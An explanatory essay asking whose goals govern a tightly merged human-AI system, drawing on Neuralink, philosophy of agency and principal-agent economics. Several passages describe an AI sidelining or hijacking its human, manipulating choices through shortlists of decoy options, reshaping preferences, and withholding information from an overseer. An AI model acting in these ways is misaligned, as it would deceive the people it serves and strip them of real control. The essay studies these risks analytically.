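# Which Part's Goals Govern a Tightly Coupled Human-AI System

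## The proposal to merge with AI and the question it raises

Merging with AI is a proposal to join people to AI systems so closely that person and machine think and act as one. Its best-known supporters expect AI to far surpass human intelligence, and they hope a merger would keep AI working for human ends. Silicon Valley calls this event the Merge. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine cover story *The Merge* describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The AI part of the joined system would know far more than the human part and think far faster, so it is not clear that the human would go on deciding what the whole system is for.

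### Reading from the brain and writing to it

The proposal usually relies on a brain-computer interface, a device that carries signals between a brain and a computer. An interface that reads the brain records the activity of nerve cells, and software infers from it what the person is trying to do. The implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016, works this way. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads lined with electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) that software then translates the activity that goes with an intended movement into computer commands. The first recipient, in January 2024, was Noland Arbaugh, a man paralyzed from the neck down, who moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Brain activity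 can also be read without surgery, through EEG, which picks it up from the scalp. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026), unresponsive patients in intensive care can control a computer tone this way.

An interface can also write to the brain, usually by stimulating nerve cells electrically. Neuralink is developing one for people who cannot see, called Blindsight, which bypasses the eyes. Neurotech Reports describes a stimulation chip with 1,680 channels that would send signals directly to the visual part of the brain. According to Fortune, Musk has also said that computers will one day beam information back into the brain more generally. A visual prosthesis is a long way from putting a thought in someone's head, but it already differs in kind from the implant Arbaugh uses to move a cursor, because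 it changes what happens in the person's brain instead of only giving the computer information about the person. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, treats stimulation as an exposure on top of the risks of the implant itself.

A person can be coupled to an AI without an implant. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice a dozen times a day is loosely coupled to it. People who let an AI agent draft their messages and choose what they read are more tightly coupled. The tightest coupling would be a two-way implant through which an AI picked up a person's intentions and returned ideas. But physical closeness is a poor measure of influence. Arbaugh takes no advice from the electrodes in his cortex, while a heavy chatbot user without an implant may take a great deal from the chatbot.

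### The case for merging

Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* gives the fullest case for merging with AI. The blogger Tim Urban wrote the roughly 38,000-word essay in 2017 after interviewing Musk. Musk believes superintelligent AI is coming regardless of what people want. His argument for merging with it rests on bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between person and machine in a given time. Someone using a phone can send information only as fast as two thumbs can type. A fast AI would gain little by waiting for that, so it would act separately from people, and the more separate it became, the more likely it would be to turn on them. Musk thinks enough bandwidth would integrate the two, so that the AI would be *you* rather than "other". It would relate to your cortex as your cortex does to the limbic system, a set of older structures involved in emotion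 and drives. Otherwise, he expects humans to end up as something like house cats, which he considers one of the good outcomes.

Urban also suggests how the merger would feel. People who need food say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, he suggests, a person whose implanted AI solved a problem would say "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like thinking something over. He admits that the idea is hard to grasp. It clicked for him one night while he was rereading Musk's words, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, they both ended up confused.

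The case for merging is also political. Musk wants everyone who wishes for such an AI to have one, so that "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide the future together. Urban argues that spreading AI power this widely would let people check one another, so no tyrant or rogue system could easily dominate. This argument assumes that each person directs their own AI. If the AI half directs the person instead, and most people rent that half from the same few companies, the billions of symbiotes might pursue only a few distinct sets of goals.

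Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gets to a similar place by a different road. A merge can take many forms, according to Altman, in *The Merge* (2017): electrodes in the brain would count, and so would everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thinks it is "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and it would be better to have a single team. If that fails, humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to something larger.)

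Altman's essay gives odd evidence that the merge has already begun. He writes that phones control people and tell them what to do, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that he himself has a very hard time resisting the algorithms. If this is what an early merger looks like, it is not obvious that the human part is in control.

### Neuralink and Merge Labs in late 2026

In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink is now recruiting people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by the time of the announcement, but Silverman notes that the implant remains investigational. Tu finds that, across the wider field, implants are moving from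 the laboratory into homes while the evidence on their safety is still fragmented, with small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up.

Neuralink's engineers also reported a record of 11.32 bits per second in October, roughly equivalent to picking one of 2,500 equally likely options every second. That is a lot for someone who cannot move their hands, but tiny by the standard of the argument from bandwidth. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), Musk said the link might reach a megabit per second in five years, which is about 88,000 times the record. In 2017, he forecast that people with no disability could be using such implants in eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* replied at the time that this was not going to happen. The forecast period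 ends in 2027, and the human studies that Neuralink lists are still for people with serious medical conditions. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, Musk spoke again in January 2026 of implants that would go beyond repair and dramatically augment intelligence and the senses.

Altman has a company in the field too, Merge Labs, which he co-founded in a personal capacity. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. OpenAI is one of the investors, and TechInformed puts the valuation at roughly $850 million. Merge Labs hopes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, without invasive surgery, according to Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*.

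Brain signals are noisy, so something has to judge what the person meant, and that judgment bears directly on who decides. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects that high-bandwidth interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited signals. Neuralink set its record with models trained on 50,000 hours of brain recordings. Software that learns from data is therefore already interpreting people's intentions before they are carried out. This hardly matters with a cursor, since the user sees at once when it goes the wrong way. But if the intention is something like patching things up with a brother, the software has far more latitude in interpreting it, and the person is much less likely to notice a wrong guess.

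### Doubts about merging

A *composite* is a system of two or more parts, called *components*, so closely coupled that the system acts as one. The components of a merged human and AI are the person and the AI. A *capability asymmetry* is a large difference between components in knowledge, speed or skill.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for coping with advanced AI, reports an argument by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that joining brains to computers would be pointless. He argues that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological component would be insignificant, and the hybrid mind would hardly differ from a pure AI. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who favors linking brains to computers, makes the same argument and expects the links to let people keep pace for only a couple of additional decades.

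Competition makes this worse. Once the AI surpasses the human in most of the skills a task needs, the human limits what the pair can do. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav points out that AI systems with no human attached might then outcompete the pairs.

Still, processing power is an unreliable guide to control. A thermostat uses a tiny share of a building's energy but sets the temperature. De Garis's argument shows at most that the human would do very little of the composite's thinking. Showing that the human would also lose control requires a further argument, which niplav, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, offers.

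niplav complains that nobody has explained what merging *is*, and considers some possibilities. The person might score possible outcomes while the AI pursues the highest-scoring one, take over one job inside the AI, such as long-term planning, or have the power to overrule its choices. But someone at a keyboard could probably do all of this too, only more slowly, so "merging" mostly comes down to faster interaction. That gives only a constant-factor gain. If an interface makes a person twice as good at supervising an AI, the gain is gone once the AI is twice as capable. In general, the gain from an interface that multiplies the person's speed by $k$ is gone after the AI's capability doubles $\log_2 k$ times, so even a thousandfold improvement lasts for about ten doublings. Urban put a version of this worry to Musk, who granted that bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally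 correct". That may be so, but how much time it gains depends on how fast the AI is improving.

niplav's more serious objection is about motive. Suppose the AI is unaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its human does not share, and suppose the human can interfere with what it does. Each time the human interferes, the AI achieves less of its goal. It therefore has a reason to remove the human's influence, and it has that reason almost whatever the goal happens to be. Merging does nothing to weaken the reason, and it brings the human within easier reach. With write access to the nervous system, niplav argues, an AI could more readily hijack the person outright. People have long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain did not evolve to withstand hostile signals at the level of its own cells.

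A read-only interface would avoid this danger. It would also solve Musk's complaint about how slowly people type with their thumbs, since that is a problem of output. But it could not deliver the merger that Urban describes, which is the most appealing version and also the most exposed to this danger. In that merger, an AI's answer appears as one's own thought, which is only possible if something writes it into the brain.

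niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned, or is not a maximizer (a system that pushes its goal as far as it can). Carl Shulman, a researcher whom a commenter on niplav's post quotes, is curter: the plan basically requires an aligned AI to link with, which makes the link superfluous. A lot rests here on the assumption, which niplav states openly, that AI systems are maximizers with goals of their own. An AI component with no lasting goals would have no motive to sideline anybody. It could still tilt decisions through what it suggested and what it left out, but the argument from motive would not explain why. niplav, for what it is worth, came away from the exercise slightly *more* favorable to brain-computer interfaces than before, while remaining unconvinced.

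The main reply to de Garis comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy, who think the outcome depends on how one extends the brain. A prosthetic extension could in principle use the same basic architecture as the brain and integrate with it gradually, and its owner might then stay roughly human-like and keep their original values. This seems plausible, because if the new part works like the old parts and grows into them slowly, the system need never contain a second agent with its own agenda. But Urban describes something different, a link to a customized AI in the cloud. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that programs very unlike a brain could substantially change how the brain works, and that even smaller differences might lead people to adopt "cyborg values". They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might outsource many of their skills to external modules that alter their values,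 and that those who did so would outcompete those who refused. In that case, people would give up their values gradually to gain an advantage, without the AI having to seize control.

### Work, selfhood and goals

The promise of merging with AI depends on whose goals prevail when the human's and the AI's goals conflict. People who argue about merging often answer a different question and think they have answered this one. De Garis focuses on which component performs most of the work, which is fairly clearly the AI when it is much more capable than the human. Urban focuses on which component feels like "me". Neither the division of work nor the feeling of selfhood determines whose goals prevail.

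How much of the work a part does, and whether it feels like part of oneself, do not determine whether its goals govern the whole system. A navigation app does nearly all the work of planning a route, but the driver still picks the destination. Smokers who are trying to quit feel both the craving and the resolution as their own, so they cannot tell from that feeling which will win. Altman never took the algorithms behind his feeds for a part of himself, yet they steered him. An AI that felt exactly like one's own inner voice might be faithfully serving one's goals or setting them, and it could be impossible to tell which.

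## What it means for one part's goals to govern the whole

The *governing goals* of a composite are the goals that determine what it does when its components' goals differ. An experiment, real or imagined, can identify them. The experimenter changes one component's goals, keeps the other's fixed, and sees how much the behavior of the whole changes, then repeats the test with the components swapped.

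Suppose an AI agent books a woman's vacations. When she tires of beaches, the agent switches to booking mountain trips, so her goals govern the destination. Later the agent comes to favor hotels that pay a commission, and she ends up in different hotels although her tastes haven't changed. The agent's goals now govern the choice of hotel. Because different parts' goals can govern different kinds of decisions, saying that the human is in charge means little without specifying which decisions.

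### Why only conflict is informative

If the woman and the agent both want to go to the mountains, a week there is no evidence about which of them governs. Ten years of happy vacations are not much better evidence, because they are equally consistent with an agent that serves her and one that would overrule her the first time they disagreed.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes a formal version of this problem. It presents an algorithm that uses the results of experiments on a system to identify which variables are decisions, what those decisions aim at, and which of them belong to the same agent. One of the paper's cases is an assistance game, in which a human knows her own preferences, a robot can only infer them from what she does, and both receive the same payoff. The algorithm assigns every decision to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this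 an error and hope to fix it, but it is understandable, because the algorithm groups decisions by their aims and all the decisions in this game have the same aim.

An experimenter can tell whose goals govern without waiting for a real conflict, by working out what would happen if one component wanted something else. In the assistance game, if the human's preferences changed, she would act differently, and the robot, which is trying to infer those preferences, would adjust to match. The robot has no separate preferences to change. The human's goals therefore govern the whole system, even though the two never disagree and an observer could take them for one agent.

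Holding the other component's goals fixed can hide an AI's influence. If the AI influences the system by changing what the person wants, the test blocks that influence and makes the AI look powerless. The test therefore needs a second run in which her goals can change. If new AI goals make no difference while her goals are fixed, but a year of daily conversation changes what she wants and the composite's behavior changes accordingly, then the AI governs in the long run, through her. It also matters whether she can change the AI's goals in turn, by retraining it or just by telling it what she wants.

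### Four kinds of control

A component can influence a decision by making the final choice, vetoing the other component's proposals, choosing which options the other considers, or shaping the other's preferences. Each of these can be a *control point*, a place in a composite where a small intervention changes what the whole does. Control over options and preferences is easy to overlook because the person subject to it still makes every choice herself.

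A small calculation shows how much the list of options can matter. A composite has to pick one of 1,000 options. Each option has one value for the human and another for the AI, all drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ such values averages $n/(n+1)$, so a human who picks from the whole set can expect 1000/1001, or about 0.999. Her favorite is worth 0.5 to the AI on average.

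Now let the AI shortlist its three favorites and let the human pick among them. She can expect the best of three random values, which is 3/4. The AI can expect the average of its top three:

$$\frac{1000+999+998}{3 \times 1001} = 0.998$$

The AI gives up 0.001 compared with choosing outright. The human gives up about half of what a free choice would gain her over picking at random. In general, with a shortlist of $k$ out of $n$ options, the human's expected value is $k/(k+1)$ and the AI's is $1-\frac{k+1}{2(n+1)}$.

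| Arrangement | Human expects | AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| Human picks from all 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| AI shortlists 100, human picks | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| AI shortlists 10, human picks | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| AI shortlists 3, human picks | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| AI proposes its favorites in order, human vetoes anything worth under 0.9 to her | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| AI picks outright | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| AI replaces her values with its own, then she picks from all 1,000 | 0.5 by her old values | 0.999 |

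With the shortlist of three, the human keeps the recognized right to decide (what economists call formal authority), but the AI has most of the effective control (real authority). In the intervention test, how far the choice moves matters as well as how often it changes. Giving the human new values at random changes the choice two times in three, but that rate overstates her control, because the choice can only move to one of the other two items on the list. Giving the AI new values changes the choice more than 99 percent of the time, and the new choice could be anything in the original thousand.

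The veto protects the human better than one might expect, provided she can keep refusing without losing anything. If she refuses everything worth less than 0.9 to her, she will, on average, hear ten proposals and accept one worth 0.95. If she can refuse only once, and refusing leaves her with nothing, the veto protects her very little.

The example assumes that the human judges the three items correctly and cannot ask for others. It also assumes that the AI lists its true favorites regardless of which one she will pick. An AI that could predict her choice would do better to list its favorite beside two options she likes even less. She would still make the final choice, but she would pick the AI's favorite almost every time, and her expected value would drop to 0.5.

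The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the human's and the AI's values are unrelated. If they match exactly, the shortlist makes neither side worse off, and both expect 0.999. If each option has an even chance of being worth exactly the same to both and is otherwise independent, the human expects about 0.97 with three items, nearly as much as with a thousand. If the values are exact opposites, the AI's three favorites are her three worst options, and she expects 0.003. She may not be able to tell from three items whether the AI's values match or oppose her own.

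The last row of the table shows why satisfaction is poor evidence of control. Judged by her new values, the human's choice has an expected worth of 0.999. The AI doesn't need to change her values that much to benefit. If it only gets her to weigh its values equally with her own, she will pick something worth about 0.98 to each of them. By her old values she has lost 0.02, which she would probably never notice, while the worth of her choice to the AI has risen from 0.5 to 0.98. When two parties want unrelated things and have plenty of options, one can take a large share of control from the other without doing it much harm. The limited harm is reassuring, but it also means that people could give up control without feeling any loss.

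### What it takes to have a goal

All this supposes that an observer can tell what a component or a composite is aiming at. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as most people assume of an alarm clock. The intentional stance involves treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior can be reliably predicted this way really has beliefs, and he applies the strategy to chess computers, clams and thermostats.

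On this view, a composite's governing goals are the ones an observer needs in order to predict it. But Dennett's rule for attributing desires is to begin with those the system *ought* to have, which for a person include survival, comfort and food. Anyone watching a human with an AI in her head will therefore begin by attributing human desires to the pair, and will have no reason to revise that attribution until a prediction fails. His earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) adds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain or predict it. The woman's friends might reasonably treat her and her booking agent as one traveler, while the hotel chain that pays the commission has good reason to treat them as two.

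MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their score compares two ways of predicting a system's choices: supposing that it pursues some goal $U$, and supposing that it picks at random. For one decision among $n$ options, it is

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d) \propto e^{\beta U(d)}$$

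where $d$ is the option the system chose and $\pi_\beta(d)$ is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave it. The number $\beta$ stands for how competently the system pursues the goal, and the score uses whichever value predicts best, since a clumsy agent can still have a goal. In their example a mouse heads toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best cheese-seeking model gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that never went wrong would score 0.69, the maximum with two options.

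With 1,000 options, the maximum score is 6.9. When the human picks from all of them, the composite scores 6.9 on her goals and 0 on the AI's. When she picks from the three-item shortlist, it scores about 0.4 on hers and a little over 5 on the AI's. These scores are far more lopsided than the expected values, which are 0.75 for her and 0.998 for the AI. About 250 of the 1,000 options are worth at least 0.75 to her, so choosing one of them is weak evidence that the composite was aiming at her goals, whereas it is very unlikely to choose one of the AI's top three by accident.

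The score has two drawbacks for this purpose. When MacDermott and colleagues tested it on agents in a small grid world, enlarging the target area lowered the agents' score for that goal, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of what an agent is after. Likewise, the goals of people who would be happy with almost anything may score low even if the composite is faithfully serving them. The score also ignores direction, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

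They also prove that if a system pursues one goal entirely through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high on the intermediate goal. A composite that kept its human healthy only to keep its hardware running would therefore score at least as high on her health as on the hardware. To find out which goal it was ultimately pursuing, someone would have to break the link between her health and the hardware and watch what the composite did next.

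Kenton and colleagues build that kind of experiment into their definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt either if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The same often holds for a trained AI system, whose policy is frozen once training ends. The goals in the AI half of a composite may therefore belong to the software or to the company that trains it, depending on how the product works in practice.

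The definition also distinguishes deliberate preference-shaping from accidental influence. A recommender system might change its users' opinions as a side effect, or because changed opinions bring in more clicks. To tell which, one can ask whether it would recommend different things if opinions responded differently to what it showed. Kenton and colleagues apply this test to a proposed safer design, which rewards the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. They find that if the model learned from past users, the recommender's policy still depends on how people's opinions respond, so it may still be steering them in a goal-directed way.

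A composite's goals might belong to neither component. According to LSE's *Now available* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above their members. When a group votes, its position can differ from its members' views. For example, three directors might agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is safe but will lose money, and one thinks it will make money but is unsafe. Two of the three consider it safe and two consider it profitable, but two oppose the launch. To be consistent, the board has to adopt at least one position that most of its members reject. A human and an AI could similarly settle into a pattern that neither would have chosen, and changing either one's goals might then barely affect that pattern.

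### Wants that somebody else has altered

In the table's last row, the human's choice follows her wants perfectly, but the AI gave her those wants. Whether she still governs depends partly on what makes a want a person's own.

Harry Frankfurt argued that people own the desires they endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains this with two addicts who both want the drug and want to abstain. One does not want the craving to move her, so when it does, she takes the drug against her own will. The other is glad to be moved by the craving. On Frankfurt's account she takes the drug freely, even though she could not have done otherwise, because her higher-level desire, a wish about which desire should move her, agrees with the one that does.

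This works reasonably well for an AI that plants a craving and leaves the rest of the person alone, since she can notice the craving and resent it, but it works badly if the AI can also change her higher-order desires. The encyclopedia raises the case of an addict whose willingness is itself an effect of the drug, and Frankfurt's view seems to imply that she still acts of her own free will.

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) retells a thought experiment by Alfred Mele in which Beth has worked for years to become a kind person. One night a team of psychologists erases her values and installs those of Chuck, who has trained himself to enjoy cruelty. Her memory stays intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbor George. The wish surprises her, but after thinking it over she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him. Beth passes Frankfurt's test, but Mele (2025), in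 *Moral Responsibility*, denies that people in her position act freely or are responsible for what they do. His claim applies to people who were responsible for their long-standing values, where those values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing until recent manipulation, without their consent, suddenly and radically replaced them.

Cyr sides with Frankfurt. He argues that nobody controls the character they start life with, so if freedom required having controlled the character one acts from, no one could become free. He draws on a story by Greg Egan about Mark, a man with brain damage whose neural implant combines patterns from 4,000 dead men. Mark can adjust his own tastes with an imaginary slider, and he sets himself to crave nothing more toxic than fruit. He worries that none of his choices are really his, then decides that everyone has to make a life out of an inheritance they did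 not choose.

Derk Pereboom uses the same similarity to argue the opposite, that nobody has this sort of freedom. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes his four cases. In each, Professor Plum murders White after deliberating in a way that meets the usual conditions for acting freely. In the first case, neuroscientists with radio-like technology press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he decides. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his upbringing shaped his reasoning, and in the fourth there is only ordinary cause and effect. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case and that no change from one case to the next is relevant to his responsibility. Some critics reply that Plum is responsible in some of the cases, and others that he is responsible in all of them,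 or at least that nobody has shown otherwise.

It is easier to tell who governs than who is to blame. Whether or not Beth killed George freely, she killed him because the psychologists wanted her to. If they had wanted her to help him, they would have installed values that led her to do that instead. Frankfurt could agree, since he accepted that someone else may be responsible for the fact that a person's will is free. Beth can therefore act of her own free will, in his sense, while the psychologists' goals govern what she does.

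Pereboom's cases also separate the question of whether Plum is responsible from the question of whose goals govern him. Pereboom points out that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that nobody designed had altered him. That may be right, but such a machine has no goals that could govern Plum. He would be governed only by his own new goals, which arose by accident. Timing also matters to whose goals govern, although Pereboom thinks it irrelevant to blame. Scientists who programmed Plum forty years ago can no longer control him, while those with the button can change his mind again tomorrow if they dislike how things are going. An AI with write access to the brain would be in the same position as the scientists with the button.

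Consent also changes whose goals govern. When Mark gives himself a taste for fruit, his new craving serves a goal he already had. Someone who asked an AI to dull their interest in gambling would also be governing, especially if they could later undo the change.

Slow change is the hard case because Mele's condition concerns a sudden transformation, and a person whom an AI gradually coaxed over ten years might endorse every step. The run of the intervention test that leaves the person's goals free to respond helps here. If an AI with different goals would have produced a person with correspondingly different values, the AI has been governing, even if its influence was gentle.

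People who had an AI from birth would be harder to judge, because they would have no earlier values to compare with their current ones. They would resemble Ernie, a character in Mele's work whose entire life was planned by someone else. Mele contends that Ernie is unfree, and Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, replies that the case does not threaten the view that free will is compatible with determinism. To answer the narrower question of whether the planner's goals govern Ernie's life, one would have to ask how that life would have gone if the planner had wanted something else.

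### Whether a true merger has parts that could compete

In Urban's picture of merging, the person experiences the AI's solution as "I got it". If so, perhaps there is just one mind with one set of goals, and asking which part governs makes no more sense than asking which half of someone's brain wants food.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known defense of a related view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. If they are right, being part of his mind makes the notebook a better control point, because he trusts it as other people trust their memories. If someone changed the address, Otto would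 walk to the wrong place without hesitating.

Kenton and colleagues provide more technical support for the idea of a single agent. In one common design for learning systems, an actor picks the actions that a critic rates highly, while the critic tries to predict the actual reward. A detailed diagram of this system shows two agents with different aims. A diagram with fewer variables shows one agent pursuing reward, and the researchers accept both as accurate. So a merged human and AI can truly be one agent. But the critic is still part of the system when the simpler diagram leaves it out, and anyone who tampered with its ratings would completely redirect the actor.

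A merged human-AI system still has separate parts as long as someone can change one part's goals without changing the other's. This would be easy to check with Urban's customized AI in the cloud, because the company would eventually update it. If the merged system wanted different things after an update that didn't directly alter the person's brain, then the AI had goals of its own that could compete with the person's, even if the person felt they had simply changed their mind.

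A person and an AI could conceivably fuse so thoroughly that nobody could change one separately from the other, perhaps through the gradual, brain-like extension that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe. The intervention test could not be applied to such a system, but one could still ask how much of what it wants comes from what the person wanted beforehand. The answer might be nearly everything or nearly nothing, and the fusion could feel equally seamless either way. Before fusing, the person and the AI would spend some time as two coupled components, when one of them might be much better placed than the other to decide what the fused system would want.

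## Economic models of a principal who knows less than the agent

Economists have long studied partnerships in which one party has the right to decide and the other has most of the knowledge, usually a boss and a subordinate or a client and an adviser. The *principal* wants something done, and the *agent* does it. In a merged system, the human would presumably be the principal and the AI the agent. Economists use models to work out what happens if both parties pursue their own interests intelligently. These models can show that certain conditions would lead to a loss of control, but not whether a human and an AI would meet those conditions.

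### Approving what one cannot judge

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a principal and an agent who choose at most one of several projects that look identical at first. Some would do real harm, so the principal would rather do nothing than pick one blindly. Each party can investigate, and either learns what every project is worth or learns nothing. If the principal learns these values, she picks her own favorite. If only the agent learns them, he has real authority even though she keeps formal authority. He proposes his favorite, and she approves it because it is worth something to her and any substitute might be much worse.

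Suppose a principal has the right to overrule her agent. She learns the facts 10 percent of the time and he learns them 90 percent of the time, independently. Her choice prevails whenever she knows the facts, which is 10 percent of cases. His prevails when only he knows them, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. In the other 9 percent neither knows them, and they do nothing. If she gave him the right to decide, his choice would prevail in 90 percent of cases and hers in 1 percent. Her right to overrule him therefore matters in only 9 percent of cases, when both know the facts.

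The imbalance also reinforces itself, because the principal has less reason to investigate as the agent becomes better informed. Suppose her favorite project is worth $B$ to her, and the agent's favorite is worth 80 percent as much to her on average. She gains $0.6B$ by finding out the facts herself if he knows them half the time, but only $0.28B$ if he knows them 90 percent of the time. Aghion and Tirole add that urgency and overload have a similar effect, since a principal with too much to supervise ends up endorsing many projects she would otherwise have rejected. Someone whose AI made hundreds of decisions an hour for her would be both hurried and overloaded.

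The agent may not want the principal to know more. If she can overrule him, he gains from sharing information that would help her investigate only if the fraction of his best payoff that he would get from her favorite project is larger than his own chance of knowing the facts. An agent who knows them 90 percent of the time will therefore withhold the information unless her favorite is worth more than 90 percent as much to him as his own. If he held the right to decide, he would never lose by sharing, because her knowledge would affect the decision only when he had none. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control an AI by keeping the final say. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that the result may apply to AI systems that act strategically, and that designers may face a trade-off between giving humans the information they need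 for oversight and getting the best performance from the AI.

Rubber-stamping makes sense only if the agent's favorite project is, on average, better for the principal than nothing. Otherwise she would refuse everything, and he would get nothing either. Even an ignorant principal can make some use of her authority if the agent can prove things to her, because she can withhold approval until he has ruled out the projects that would hurt her. She can do this without knowing much herself, as long as she can check his proof.

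### Taking advice or handing over the decision

When a decision is about how much of something to do, the agent can mislead the principal by a little or a lot. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, analyzes a simple case that fits a client deciding what share of her savings to put into stocks. The right share, $x$, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Her adviser knows $x$, but he earns commission and wants her to invest $x+b$, where $b$ is his bias. Her loss is the square of the difference between the share she invests and $x$, and his is the square of the difference between that share and $x+b$.

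If she knew nothing and got no advice, she would choose 0.5 and lose about 0.083 on average. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can't credibly report exact figures. If she believed them, he would name one 0.1 too high, and once she corrected for that, he would exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in situations like this one the expert reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Here he tells her whether $x$ is below or above 0.3, and she picks the midpoint of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the truth is exactly 0.3 he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers 0.15 when the truth is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

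With $n$ ranges, her expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{12n^2} + \frac{b^2(n^2-1)}{3}$$

which comes to 0.031 for two ranges and a bias of 0.1. That is much better than guessing. But if she let the adviser decide, he would always invest 0.1 too much, and she would lose only $0.1^2$, or 0.010.

| Adviser's bias | She decides after the best available advice | He decides | He decides, up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
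| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In this example, the principal does better by handing over the decision than by taking advice whenever the advice contains any information. From a bias of 0.25 upward, the adviser can't credibly tell her anything, but she still does better by letting him decide until his bias reaches about 0.29. Beyond that, she should ignore him and choose 0.5. The 0.29 threshold is her typical error (the root mean square) when she chooses without him, so she should hand over the decision as long as his bias is smaller than that error. Dessein (2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

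This limit matters for merging because the less a person understands of what her AI is doing, the more bias she can rationally accept. People could therefore give up control of a great many decisions without anyone deceiving them. Whether their goals would still govern depends on why the agent wants $x+b$. Suppose an adviser aims at whatever suits his client, plus 0.1 for his commission. If her tastes change, he will follow them, and his own goals govern only the extra 0.1. If he merely happens to want nearly what she wants, a change in her tastes won't change the investment. Until her tastes change, she loses the same 0.010 with either adviser, so she can't tell from her losses which kind she has.

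The best arrangement in the table is to let the adviser decide but forbid him to invest more than $1-b$. The cap restrains him when the right share is high and otherwise lets him act on what he knows. This works only if the client knows the adviser's bias and the cap is enforced.

A veto is harder to assess. In the earlier example with 1,000 options, a veto protected the human well because she could judge every proposal and refuse as often as she liked. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, but Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, describes a reasonable model in which this does not hold. A veto's value depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. Under some conditions, a veto with a well-chosen default can achieve anything that other arrangements could.

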